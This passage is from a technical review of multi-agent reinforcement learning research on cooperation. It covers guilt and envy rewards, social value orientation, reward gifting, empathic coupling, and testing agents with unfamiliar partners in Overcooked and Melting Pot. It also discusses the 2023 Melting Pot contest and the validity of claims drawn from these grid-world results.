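Here rᵢ is the agent's environment reward at that step, N is the number of agents, and eᵢ is a running total of the agent's recent rewards. The term weighted by α is envy, a penalty for earning less than others. The term weighted by β is guilt, a penalty for earning more. (The printed formula mixes up the indices in the guilt term, but the paper's version for one-off games shows what it should be.)

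Agents rarely eat at the same moment, so comparing their rewards at each step would be uninformative. The comparison instead uses a running total of each agent's rewards, with a fraction γλ of the total carried over to the next step, where γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Every agent can see all the running totals.

The researchers got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has a running total of 6 and the other four have 2 each. Guilt lowers the leader's reward by 0.2 per step, while envy lowers each of the other agents' rewards by 5, the value of five apples.

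The guilt term helped mainly in Cleanup, while the envy term helped only in Harvest, where one envious agent among five could restrain the others by fining them. Hughes and colleagues explain that a guilty agent in Cleanup can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. Envy does not help there because fining a free rider does not make cleaning more attractive.

To find out how the guilt and envy terms work, the researchers delayed them until some time after the events that triggered them. Guilt then no longer helped in Cleanup, and envious agents no longer policed effectively in Harvest. The researchers conclude that the terms help agents learn. Selfish behaviour brings an immediate reward and does its damage later, and guilt applies part of the penalty as soon as the agent gets more reward than the others.

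This shows that the timing of the added reward matters, but not why the agents clean. Guilt may have given them a reason to clean that they otherwise lacked, or it may have helped them discover that cleaning increases their reward from the environment. An experimenter could find out by removing the guilt term once the agents clean reliably and continuing to train them. They should keep cleaning if it increases their reward without the guilt term.

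Guilt also leaves agents open to exploitation. It penalises an agent only for earning more reward than others, so it doesn't discourage an agent from cleaning for others who never clean. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because cooperation in Cleanup required nearly the whole group to have the guilt term.

An agent can also reduce its guilt by earning less, like the tall agents in Mao and colleagues' fruit-picking task. If an agent stays ahead of everyone, the later penalties for eating one apple add up to β/(1 − γλ). At β = 0.05, eating it is a net loss if more than 95% of the running total carries over from step to step. An agent might then leave the apple field to avoid getting further ahead, whether or not it cleans anything.

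A weight of 0.05 can outweigh an apple only because the penalty accumulates over many steps. In a one-off choice between two players, giving away one apple lowers the giver's reward by 1 and narrows the gap between them by 2, so it is worthwhile only if β is above 0.5.

The same problem affects Dictate apples, where agents with the guilt term sent their apples to the other room. An agent that has not yet eaten anything gets no apples and incurs no guilt if it sends them all away, and the result would be the same for it if it could destroy them instead. A second button that destroys the apples would be a good control. An agent that presses both buttons equally often is avoiding having more than the other agent, while one that prefers to send the apples is responding to what the other agent receives.

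### Social value orientation

Social value orientation describes how an agent wants rewards to be divided between itself and others. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues express it as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

If an agent earns as much as the others do on average, the angle is 45°. If it earns three times as much, the angle is about 18°, and if only the others earn anything, it is 90°. The designer gives each agent a target angle, and the agent learns from

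Uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |target angle − θ|,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. Guo and colleagues call a target of 0° individualistic and a target of 90° altruistic. The table shows the returns they report for five targets, rounded to whole numbers, next to the returns of agents trained on individual rewards with no such penalty.

| World | No penalty | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
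| Coins | 39 | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 81 | 75 | 75 | 299 | 310 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 77 | 72 | 72 | 226 | 234 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 210 | 208 | 416 | 630 | 648 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 6 | 51 | 292 | 321 | 401 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 104 | 105 | 105 | 107 | 228 |
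| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 23 | 23 | 24 | 35 | 53 |

An agent with a target of 0° is penalized whenever the others earn anything, because their rewards push the angle above 0°. It therefore gains by holding them back, whereas a purely selfish agent is indifferent to what they earn. In Coins, where taking the partner's coin also lowers the partner's reward, agents with this target earned 12, compared with 39 for agents without the penalty. In Mushrooms, they earned 6, compared with 232.

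The choice of baseline can greatly exaggerate the effect of altruism. In Mushrooms, returns rise from 6 at a social value orientation of 0° to 401 at 90°, but ordinary selfish agents (w = 0) already earn 232. Studies of social value orientation should therefore include agents with w = 0 for comparison.

The Arena results need a different explanation. The penalty probably interfered with learning at every target angle, since even agents with a target of 90° earned much less than agents without the penalty.

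In Harvest, returns fall slightly between 0° and 45° on all three maps and then jump, although Guo and colleagues write that returns increase with the angle and are lowest at 0°. The formula suggests that this is because a 45° target requires only equal rewards, which seven agents achieve if they strip the field equally fast. They then incur no penalty, so they have no more reason for restraint than selfish agents do. At 67.5°, each agent's target is for the others to earn 2.4 times as much as it does. An agent that earns as much as the others is now penalized, so agents hold back and the apples survive.

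The slightly higher returns at 0° may come from conflict. Agents that gain by keeping others from the apples have more reason to use the time-out beam, which leaves fewer agents harvesting and so depletes the apples more slowly. Guo and colleagues do not report beam use by angle, so this is a guess.

As with guilt, an agent with a high target can reduce its penalty by earning less. This helps explain why fully altruistic agents in Harvest left so many apples uneaten. Reward exchange avoids this problem because an agent always keeps part of what it earns, so it never gains by throwing reward away.

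### Rewards that agents pay each other

Guilt and social value orientation change which outcomes an agent finds rewarding. Researchers can instead let agents reward each other, in which case an agent may help others to earn rewards from them.

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten agents in Harvest a beam that sends a reward of 1, split equally among all agents within range. They compared three rules for who pays:

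- Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses the 1 that it gives.
- Under the fixed-budget rule, each agent can give away 40 per episode at no cost to itself.
- Under the replenishable-budget rule, an agent earns the right to give away 1 for every two apples it collects.

The agents also had the usual time-out beam. Without gifts, they showed the collapse that Perolat and colleagues had found, emptying the field between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500. Agents with either kind of budget collapsed just as badly. Those with zero-sum gifts recovered almost immediately and reached their final level nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

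Lupu and Precup attribute this to the agents' skill at shooting each other rather than to generosity. Early in training, agents often act at random, so they sometimes give by accident. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses 1 for each accidental gift if anyone is in range. Lupu and Precup believe that agents learned to shoot whoever stood in front of them partly to avoid these losses. The agents could therefore already shoot well when the apples began to run out, which let them keep the number of harvesters down.

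Under all three rules, the agents eventually stopped giving almost entirely. Agents with a budget still chose the gift action occasionally, but only as a way to wait after their budget ran out. An experimenter who counted gift actions without checking whether anyone received a reward would mistake this for generosity.

The researchers also tested saved agents with both beams disabled, so that they could neither shoot nor give. Agents saved at the end of training all stripped the field. The high return had depended on removing harvesters, and the agents had not learned lasting restraint. For a while in the middle of training, agents with zero-sum gifts harvested more carefully than the others in this test. Lupu and Precup attribute this to the gifts, but their main evidence is that the giving and the restraint happened at the same time.

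In a method called Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents (LIO), each agent learns which rewards to give others by tracking how those rewards change the recipients' learning. Kong, Huang and colleagues point out in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* that LIO does not deduct these rewards from the giver's own reward. The rewards therefore add new reward to the game, which partly changes the dilemma the agents are supposed to solve.

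Their own method, LASE, takes gifts out of the giver's reward and sets their size by a formula. Agent i gives agent j a share of its reward equal to

wᵢⱼ = (Q − Q̄ⱼ) / ((N − 1) × (Qmax − Qmin)).

Q is the return agent i expects after everyone's latest actions. Q̄ⱼ is the return i would have expected on average, given its prediction of j's likely actions. Qmax and Qmin are the returns i would expect after j's best and worst possible actions. If the result is negative, the gift is zero.

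For example, suppose one of four agents expects a return of 10 after its neighbour cleans and would have expected 4 otherwise. If the agent had thought its neighbour equally likely to clean or not, the average is 7, and the neighbour receives (10 − 7)/(3 × 6), or one-sixth, of the agent's reward at that step. If the agent had been certain that its neighbour would clean, the average would be 10 and the gift would be zero, because the formula rewards only help that exceeds expectations.

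Kong and colleagues tested LASE in a small version of Cleanup with four agents. In the run they describe in detail, one agent did all the cleaning and collected no apples, but it was working in return for gifts from the other three, which gave it the largest ones.

The reported equality score for this group is 0.80, compared with 0.50 for a group trained to maximise its total reward. Gifts may explain only a small part of the difference. In the comparison group, only two agents collected apples. Among four agents, equality is 0.5 if two earn equal amounts and the other two earn nothing. If three earn equal amounts, it is 0.75 even without gifts.

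Two other experiments give better evidence that gifts affect behaviour. A LASE agent placed with three partners that followed fixed rules gave a larger share to the one that always cleaned than to the one that always collected apples. When it was placed with three selfish learners, one of them began to clean. An agent trained to maximise the group's reward, which included everyone's apples, did all the cleaning itself when placed with the same kind of partners, and earned nothing of its own. Both groups earned about the same total, but only in the LASE group did the cleaner receive gifts for cleaning.

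Kong and colleagues also ran an ablation in which they removed the part of LASE that predicts what others will do and treated every action as equally likely. In Cleanup, the average share of reward given away rose from 35% to 46%, while the groups performed only slightly worse. Predicting others therefore let agents cooperate while giving away less reward, but it did not produce the cooperation. A further control would give the same total reward to a partner chosen at random. If the cleaner still cleaned, the link between helping and receiving reward would not be the cause either.

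### When the payoffs change

If agents help because others reward them, the reward has to outweigh what they lose by helping. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an incentive method can stop working when the payoffs are rescaled. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, LIO produced a high level of cooperation with the original payoffs but failed with the rescaled ones, although greed and fear were motives to defect in both cases.

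Inequity aversion, which combines guilt and envy, failed with both sets of payoffs, so the comparison does not show that rescaling harmed it. In principle, rescaling should not harm it, since multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies guilt and envy by ten. Social value orientation is more sensitive to rescaling because its angle depends only on the ratio of rewards. If every apple were worth 10 instead of 1, the penalty would count for a tenth as much relative to the rewards.

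Altmann and colleagues propose a method called DRIVE, in which the payments depend on differences between the agents' rewards. It works in three steps:

1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. A neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent from its own.

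In one example game, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. If only one agent cooperates, it gets −3 and the defector gets 0. If the defector reports its 0 to a cooperator whose recent average is −3, the difference of −3 leaves the defector with −3 and the cooperator with 0. Exploiting a cooperator now yields the worst payoff in the game. Multiplying all payoffs by ten would also multiply the differences by ten, so the better choice would stay the same. A related method with fixed incentives needs an incentive of at least 1 in this game and would need 10 after the same change.

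The researchers prove that DRIVE favours mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and report that it also sustained cooperation in more complex worlds with changing rewards. They note that the proof concerns incentives and does not guarantee that agents will learn to cooperate. The method also relies on every agent to follow the exchange and report its reward truthfully, though a selfish agent would have reason not to.

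Changing the payoffs also tests why agents help. If the experimenter doubles the value of the apples but leaves the payments for cleaning unchanged, agents that clean for the payments should start to leave the river as training continues. Agents that keep cleaning are probably not doing it for the payments.

### Seeing a need and being affected by it

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) separates whether a helper can see that its partner is in need from whether that need affects the helper's own reward. Other studies often combine the two. The agents try to keep their energy at a healthy level. An agent's "drive" is the distance between its energy and that level, and the agent earns reward by reducing this distance.

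In the simplest of their three worlds, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that has no other source of food. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low, and it then stays low until the agent eats. (The text states that passing food raises the passing agent's energy, which must be a misprint for the partner's.)

The researchers compared four kinds of helper. In two of them, the drive was the helper's own drive plus half of its partner's.

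| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in its own | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food often, whether or not the partner needs it |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food mainly when the partner needs it |

Seeing the partner's need did not alone lead to help, but it made help more precise when the helper's reward also depended on that need. Counting how often a helper fed a hungry partner would not show this clearly, because affective helpers fed their partners so often that the partners were rarely hungry.

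The same division appeared in a corridor where the helper had to carry food to a trapped partner, and in an open field where both agents could move and either could become too weak to find food. In both environments, helpers whose drive did not include the partner's drive showed no prosocial behaviour. Each condition was run 20 times, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

In the food-sharing world, an episode fails if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps. This complicates the interpretation, because a partner's hunger can cut short the helper's episode, which could give even a selfish helper a reason to share. Selfish helpers rarely shared, so this incentive was not enough by itself, but it may have added to the effect of the shared drive.

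*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, by Aishik Sanyal, removes this possible incentive. The partner's death does not end the helper's episode. Sanyal also replaced learning with a hand-built planner, which predicts the results of possible action sequences and picks the one with the best score. The planner's score depends on a distress signal:

distress = own energy shortfall + λ × partner's energy shortfall

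Here λ, which is unrelated to the λ in the guilt formula, sets how strongly the partner's need affects the helper. In a one-step task with a single piece of food, the planner eats the food when λ is below about 0.91 and passes it when λ is higher. Passing leaves the helper with energy 0.54 instead of 0.79 and the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19, so the partner gains as much as the helper gives up.

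In the corridor task, helpers with λ = 0 never brought food to the partner, even when they had access to its state. Helpers affected by the partner's need delivered the food at step 9 and ended with 0.14 less energy than they would have had otherwise.

Sanyal then tested the link with three ablations in both tasks:

| Change to the helper | Does it still help? |
|---|---|
| Sham change that leaves the link intact | Yes |
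| Link removed | No |
| Link kept, but with an incorrect signal for the partner's energy | No |

The incorrect signal makes this a better test than removal alone because it shows that the helper was responding to its partner's actual state and not just to an extra number in its distress signal. The planner recalculates its score before acting, so the changes took effect without retraining.

The study is deterministic, so repeating it with 64 random seeds produced the same behaviour every time. The repetitions confirm that there was no hidden randomness, but they do not count as 64 independent results.

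Helping also depended on metabolic load, which determines how fast agents use energy and how much they gain from food. Sanyal tested five values of λ from 0 to 1 at three levels of load. The helper rescued its partner under low load at every tested value from 0.25 up, but did not help at any value under medium or high load. Testing only under high load would show no difference between a helper affected by its partner's need and one that was not.

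### Are the results built in?

A critic could object that these experiments are circular, because the designer includes the partner's welfare in the helper's reward and then reports the resulting help as emergent prosocial behaviour.

In Sanyal's account, the partner's need changes the helper's own internal state, which the planner then regulates as usual. The planner has no separate term for the partner's welfare. The ablations show that helping depends on the partner's need affecting the helper's state.

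This answer is only partly convincing. One of the four quantities in the planner's score is the distress signal, which includes the partner's shortfall multiplied by λ. The score therefore includes the partner's welfare, even if the designer did not add it as a separate item. The helper's indifference at λ = 0 is also built in because, as Sanyal acknowledges, that setting removes the only way the partner's state could affect the score.

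The charge is weaker against Yoshida and Man's learning agents, but it still partly applies. Helpers that could see their partner's energy were free to use that information and learned not to. But their reward gave them little reason to use it, and the researchers had already predicted from a simple analysis that they would not share.

The experiments still show things that the reward formula does not. The selfish control agents test whether the environment itself rewards sharing. If they had shared their food, sharing would have carried some hidden reward, and we would have learned much less from the other agents that helped. The experiments also measure how much weight a partner's need must have before the helper acts, which was about 0.91 in one of Sanyal's two tasks and at most 0.25 in the other.

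Adding concern for others does not guarantee that agents will help, so the results do not follow from the reward alone. In Harvest, guilt had little effect, and a preference for equal rewards left agents as destructive as selfish ones. None of the levels of concern that Sanyal tried led to a rescue under medium or high load.

The objection does mean that an agent whose designer gave it concern for others is no evidence that such concern arises by itself. To study that, researchers have to leave the concern out of the reward and let it develop, for example by letting evolution set the weights. Hughes and colleagues raise this as an open question for inequity aversion. Waibel and colleagues come closer to studying it with their simulated robots, because evolution determined whether the robots shared.

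## Testing agents with partners they have not met

Agents that learn together adapt to each other, so a team can score well by relying on habits that no outsider would know. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a foraging task in which two agents move around a grid with two goal cells and earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. A pair that always goes to the first goal does perfectly, and so does a pair that always goes to the second. But an agent from one pair never earns a reward with an agent from the other, although each is as skilled as before.

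A convention is a choice that works only if the partner makes the matching choice. Agents trained with copies of themselves (self-play) easily settle on a convention because their partner always shares it.

Researchers detect conventions by training several teams from different random seeds and then pairing agents from different teams, a test called cross-play. If pairs from the same team average 200 and mixed pairs average 60, much of the same-team score depends on shared conventions. The agents' behavior can show where their conventions differ. In one kitchen, Zhang and colleagues put separately trained agents in the same situation, holding an onion just below a pot. Some preferred to step left and others to move up to the pot.

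Training partners also shape how agents handle conflicts of interest. An agent that has met only cooperators has had no reason to learn to protect itself, so a defector may be able to exploit it. A poor result with a stranger can come from mismatched conventions, exploitation, or the stranger's own poor play. Training another agent directly with that stranger gives an estimate of how well any agent could do with it.

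### Overcooked with human partners

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents trained by playing with copies of themselves (self-play) could work with people. Self-play had already produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games, but they explain why that success might not carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake helps the program. In their example, a program that expects a perfect opponent plans for a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when the opponent errs. When both players share the payoff, a program that expects a perfect partner plans for 8 and gets 1 when the partner errs.

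"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" (Carroll et al., 2019) introduced the five two-player kitchens, based on the video game Overcooked, that most later studies use. Both players receive a reward of 20 for each soup they serve. For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people and divided the recordings into two sets. They trained one model to imitate the players in each set, then used one as a training partner and the other as a stand-in for a human during testing.

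Agents trained in self-play did very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the stand-in for a human partner. So did agents from population-based training, in which agents play with each other and altered copies of the best ones replace the worst. Both kinds struggled to match even a model that imitated people. Agents trained with the first human model did better.

The stand-in's mistakes explain only part of the drop. An agent trained with the stand-in scored less with it than self-play agents did with their own copies, so no agent could have reached the self-play score with this partner. But self-play agents paired with the stand-in scored well below the agent trained with it.

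The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. In most kitchens, agents trained with the human model earned more than the other two kinds, and in some the difference was statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues attribute the gains to agents adapting to what the person was doing. In their example, a person stands near a finished soup and a supply of dishes, while the agent faces a pot that needs another onion. The layout makes it more efficient for the person to add the onion and the agent to serve the soup. An agent that expects this division of work goes to get a dish, even if the person is clearly about to fetch one.

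The results with real people deserve more weight than those with the imitation models that stood in for them. These models sometimes repeated an action endlessly, so the researchers made them move at random when they got stuck. In two of the kitchens, pairs of these models also scored well below human pairs.

### How Melting Pot tests a trained population

The players in Overcooked share a reward, so the experiments can't show how agents treat strangers whose interests differ from theirs. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced a test that covers such conflicts as well as shared goals and pure competition. It has four steps:

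1. Train a population of agents on a substrate. Researchers may use any training method and as much time in the substrate as they like, but their agents never train with the partners used in the test.
2. Freeze the agents' policies.
3. Draw some players at random from the trained population, and fill the remaining places with fixed background agents, or bots. The agents under test are called focal agents.
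4. Run many episodes and average the returns of the focal agents only.

If three focal agents in Cleanup earn 100, 80 and 60, the result is 80, whatever the four bots earn.

The random draw penalises a fixed division of labour. In the second version, Agapiou and colleagues allow the same trained agent to fill several places at once. If only one of seven trained agents ever cleans the river, a scenario with three focal agents has a 63% chance of including no cleaner. To do well, a population needs agents that can take on either job depending on what the others are doing.

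A scenario is in resident mode when focal agents outnumber the bots, and in visitor mode when the bots outnumber them. Resident mode usually tests whether the focal agents keep cooperating when a few strangers join them. Visitor mode often tests whether an agent can recognise and follow the group's existing conventions. The table shows five of the nine Cleanup scenarios that Agapiou and colleagues describe.

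| Focal agents | Bots | What the bots do | What works best for the focal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Spend much of their time cleaning, whatever the others do | Eat and leave the cleaning to the bots |
| 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean | Clean together, then return to the apples |
| 3 | 4 | Clean for 200 steps, then eat for 200 | Clean while the bots eat |
| 6 | 1 | Cleans when at least two others do | Have some agents spend time cleaning |
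| 2 | 5 | Clean when at least three others do | Get the bots to start, then eat |

The last scenario can't work exactly as described, because the bots wait for three cleaners and there are only two focal agents. Anyone who uses it should check the bots' rule in the code.

Leibo and colleagues also include a universalization test, in which every player runs the same policy. In Cleanup, the seven agents would soon run out of food if they all only ate, and would get none if they all only cleaned. The test can reveal agents that rely on others to do a particular job, but it does not measure generalisation because it needs no unfamiliar partners. In an environment where agents keep chemical reactions running, one learning algorithm did well in training and in most scenarios but poorly when a single policy controlled every agent.

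### How the bots are made

Designers first decide how a bot should behave and then choose a reward that produces this behaviour. For example, they can reward a bot directly for cleaning, even though the environment gives no reward for it. Focal agents have the harder task of learning from images and the environment's ordinary reward.

For more complicated behaviour, the designers train one network to pursue several simple goals and write a short program that switches between those goals. This is how they made the bots that clean only when others do. They then watch each candidate bot play 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots and reject it if it does not behave as intended.

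The bots are also trained agents, so they can fail with partners they have not met, including the focal agents. The designers try to prevent this by training the bots with some agents that are likely to resemble the focal ones.

### Scores and where they mislead

Returns differ widely between worlds, so the researchers convert them to a common scale:

score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

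An agent that acts at random usually gets the lowest return, and the highest usually comes from an "exploiter", an agent trained in the test scenario itself to maximise its own return.

This scale becomes misleading when exploiters do badly. In the Cleanup scenario with three free riders, the exploiters did no better than random agents because each pursued only its own reward and the river needed cleaning. Any population that does slightly better than random then gets a high score. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards with each other would give a better upper limit.

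The scale is also misleading when random agents do exceptionally badly, as in Coins, where they earn a large negative return. If random agents earned −200, agents that ignore colour earned 0 and the best agents earned 40, then ignoring colour would score 0.83. The published scores for Coins look good for this reason, although none of the tested populations had learned to cooperate.

In cooking scenarios with a competent bot, random agents did better than every trained population. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the random agents stayed out of the bot's way, while the trained agents interfered with it.

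### When group reward helped and when it hurt

The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, and the second more than doubled the substrates and tripled the scenarios. Both tested three learning algorithms, each trained once with individual rewards and once with a shared group reward.

In both versions, agents trained on individual reward scored higher on average than agents trained on group reward. One reason appeared in two worlds of the first version, one based on the Stag Hunt and the other on a game in which players prefer different conventions but need to match. With group reward, two of the algorithms did about as well in training as they did with individual reward, but their test scores were closer to those of random play. According to Leibo and colleagues, the agents trained on group reward had learned only how to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

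Others did badly because group reward had made the task itself harder to learn. Training scores help distinguish the two problems. A population that does well in training but badly in the tests has trouble with its new partners, while one that does badly in both probably never learned to play.

Cleanup gave the opposite result. In both versions, only agents trained on group reward learned policies significantly better than random. The other agents never learned to clean, so any skill at resisting exploitation was of little use to them.

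In the second version, Agapiou and colleagues also found that group reward worked best in the Stag Hunt world, where it had failed in the first version. They had changed the learning code and many of the scenarios, and they trained each population three times instead of once. The simplest algorithm also went from last to first in the ranking, probably because they had added a component that rescales rewards. The finding that neither kind of reward works best everywhere is well supported, but results for a single world or algorithm are less certain.

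### What a high score does not show

Focal agents can raise their score at the bots' expense. In three of the seven Coins scenarios, the best strategy is to take every coin regardless of colour. The harm this does to a cooperative partner does not affect the score.

Free riding can sometimes benefit the group. In the Cleanup scenario with four altruistic bots, the bots rarely eat apples, so the group earns the most reward if the focal agents eat them.

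The score also does not depend on how reward is distributed among the focal agents. Agapiou and colleagues point out that in Harvest with closed rooms, taking turns could produce the same total reward as guarding the apples and distribute it more fairly, but would not raise the score.

Researchers can also measure what the bots earn, to see how the tested agents affect strangers. Leibo and colleagues did this for scenarios without a focal majority, leaving out purely competitive games. On average, the bots earned more when they played with agents trained on group reward, so these agents were often better partners despite their lower scores. The main exceptions were the chemistry and cooking worlds, where the agents trained on group reward had not learned the task. In the Chicken world, these agents greatly increased the bots' average return but made returns slightly less equal among the bots,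 perhaps because not every bot could find a cooperative agent to exploit.

A study can use Melting Pot without testing agents with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024), for instance, describes training and testing agents on four of the substrates with a common reward, without using the scenarios, so its results show how well the agents play with familiar partners.

### The 2023 contest

A public contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023 showed how entrants could exploit this way of scoring. According to *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), more than 600 people in over 100 teams submitted agents for four worlds: Cleanup, the Prisoner's Dilemma arena, a berry-planting game for 16 players, and Territory: Rooms, in which nine players claim walls for reward.

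Teams could study 22 public scenarios while developing their agents. For the final ranking, the organisers ran 80 episodes of each of 51 hidden scenarios. Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored higher than the best earlier result.

During a ten-day practice phase, teams received scores on 12 of the hidden scenarios, almost a quarter of the final set, and could adjust their agents in response. They could not see the bots or their code, but this feedback made the test slightly less strict than one using only new scenarios.

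The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each world instead of using learning, and found ways for its agents to recognise each other. In Cleanup, the agents first lined up along one wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest of the line went to eat for the remainder of the episode. The cleaners also switched to eating once they had seen enough other players in the water. If the bots were ones that cleaned when others did, the team's agents could therefore start the cleaning and leave the bots to continue it.

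In Territory: Rooms, one team's agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. They treated any neighbour that did not perform the sequence as a bot and tried to remove it from the game. Another team used a similar signal. Both teams had hand-coded a convention that let their agents cooperate with each other and attack outsiders, and the scoring rewarded them for it.

Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the bots with low returns, especially when the teams used fixed rules. In one recording, two focal agents eliminate the only bot and then divide the territory between themselves. The top two teams also did very well in some worlds and badly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams separately in each world, made the hidden scenarios more varied and measured the welfare of all players.

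In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later tried to identify the abilities behind the scores. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues estimated how likely each entry was to succeed when a skill was needed and when it was not. They kept seven skills that made scenarios harder and multiplied the probabilities for those skills to predict each entry's score.

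Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions than higher-scoring ones, which did especially well when these skills were not needed. The researchers suggest that several leading teams, including some that used learning, may have specialised in scenarios where cooperation brought no advantage.

The evidence for deliberate specialisation is weak, because general skill at moving and collecting rewards could produce the same pattern. The model also magnifies small differences. If a scenario needs none of the seven skills, raising each of the seven probabilities from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the predicted score from 0.48 to 0.70. Many skills appeared in only a few scenarios, and the analysis did not separate a skill's effect from the effect of the world it appeared in. However, the analysis does show that the ranking is a poor guide to how cooperative the entries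 were.

### Training for unfamiliar partners

Researchers can prepare an agent for new partners by training it with a varied set. In a method called fictitious co-play, they train several self-play agents from different random seeds and save copies of each from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then learns by playing with all of these copies, so it meets partners with different conventions and levels of skill.

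However, these partners all learned to maximise the game's reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more steps than onion soup. The self-play partners all make onion soup, so an agent trained with them spoils the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes. To help people with such preferences, an agent also needs training partners that pursue goals the game does not reward.

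Designers can also make the partners' conventions differ on purpose. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* reports a 2023 test of one such method, CoMeDi, with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to score above the average for people playing with an expert human, though the evidence is modest (p = 0.045). The self-play convention was the best match for people's play in only half of the situations where the right move depended on the convention.

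Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained a set of self-play agents across thousands of randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent to play with frozen copies of them. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does next. When the researchers removed this prediction task, the new agent performed worse with unfamiliar agents.

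In the foraging task, agents trained with fixed goal positions failed when the goals moved. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions coped with new ones but did worse with new partners. When both the partner and the positions were new, the self-play agents earned about half as much as agents trained with the full method.

The method also did best with people. In two of the original kitchens, 73 participants played 200 steps with each of six agents in random order. They earned significantly more with the new agent than with any of the others, including CoMeDi's, and rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, even though four of the other agents had trained on these exact kitchens and the new agent had never seen them.

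In the human study for *CooT* (2025), another method for coordinating in Overcooked, participants played with seven agents in each kitchen and ranked them. They could identify the agents only by hat colour, so the names of the methods could not influence their rankings.

Language-model agents can also be tested with partners they have not met, though they can enter a game without having trained in it. In a grid world, one of the closest tests of this is the team of five different models in OpenSocialJax. Comparing each model's return in that team with its return among copies of itself would show how much the unfamiliar partners affect it.

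The successor to the Melting Pot contest was held at NeurIPS in 2024 and tested language-model agents in written scenarios instead of grid worlds. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) explains that the agents had to work out from their interactions what cooperation meant in an unfamiliar situation. The contest measured whether they could find opportunities for mutual gain with different partners. In a grid world, they would also have to recognise those opportunities from other players' movements.

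## Judging what the results say about people and the real world

Tests with unfamiliar partners show whether an agent's behaviour survives a change of company. Claims about people reach much further, because they assume that what happens in a simulated apple field also happens in a fishery or an office. Three questions help a reader judge such a claim:

- Did the factor that the researchers changed cause the behaviour? When Perolat and colleagues disabled the time-out beam in their apple field, the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode. Nothing else had changed, so the beam must have protected the apples.
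- Does the measure capture cooperation or helping? The number of apples left in Harvest is high when agents show restraint, but also when they leave food that nobody ever eats.
- Does the result carry over to another setting? In Melting Pot's version of Harvest, agents cooperated once they shared part of their rewards. On SocialJax's open map they had to share everything equally, so the result did not even carry over to another version of the same game.

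Psychologists call these internal, construct and external validity. Grid-world experiments are usually strongest in internal validity, because researchers control every rule and can rerun a group's whole history with one thing changed.

### Does scarcity breed conflict?

Leibo and colleagues conclude from Gathering that competition for scarce resources can produce conflict, and that abundance makes it less likely. The causal claim is sound for their agents, which fired more often when apple growth was slowed and nothing else changed.

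Beam use in Gathering is a narrower measure than the word "conflict" suggests. It measures attempts to keep a rival away from a resource, which is only one of the reasons people fight. An agent fires because it can eat more while its rival is away. Its network responds only to what is currently in view, so it can't retaliate for an earlier shot.

The claim carries over poorly, even to another grid world. In the apple field of Perolat and colleagues, agents began shooting each other when apples were very scarce, but they kept doing so as training continued, the harvest recovered and apples became more abundant. People can also trade, agree to take turns or leave, none of which Gathering allows. A more defensible claim is that shortage increases the temptation to exclude others where excluding them is easy and nobody can negotiate.

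### Models for hypotheses or stand-ins for people

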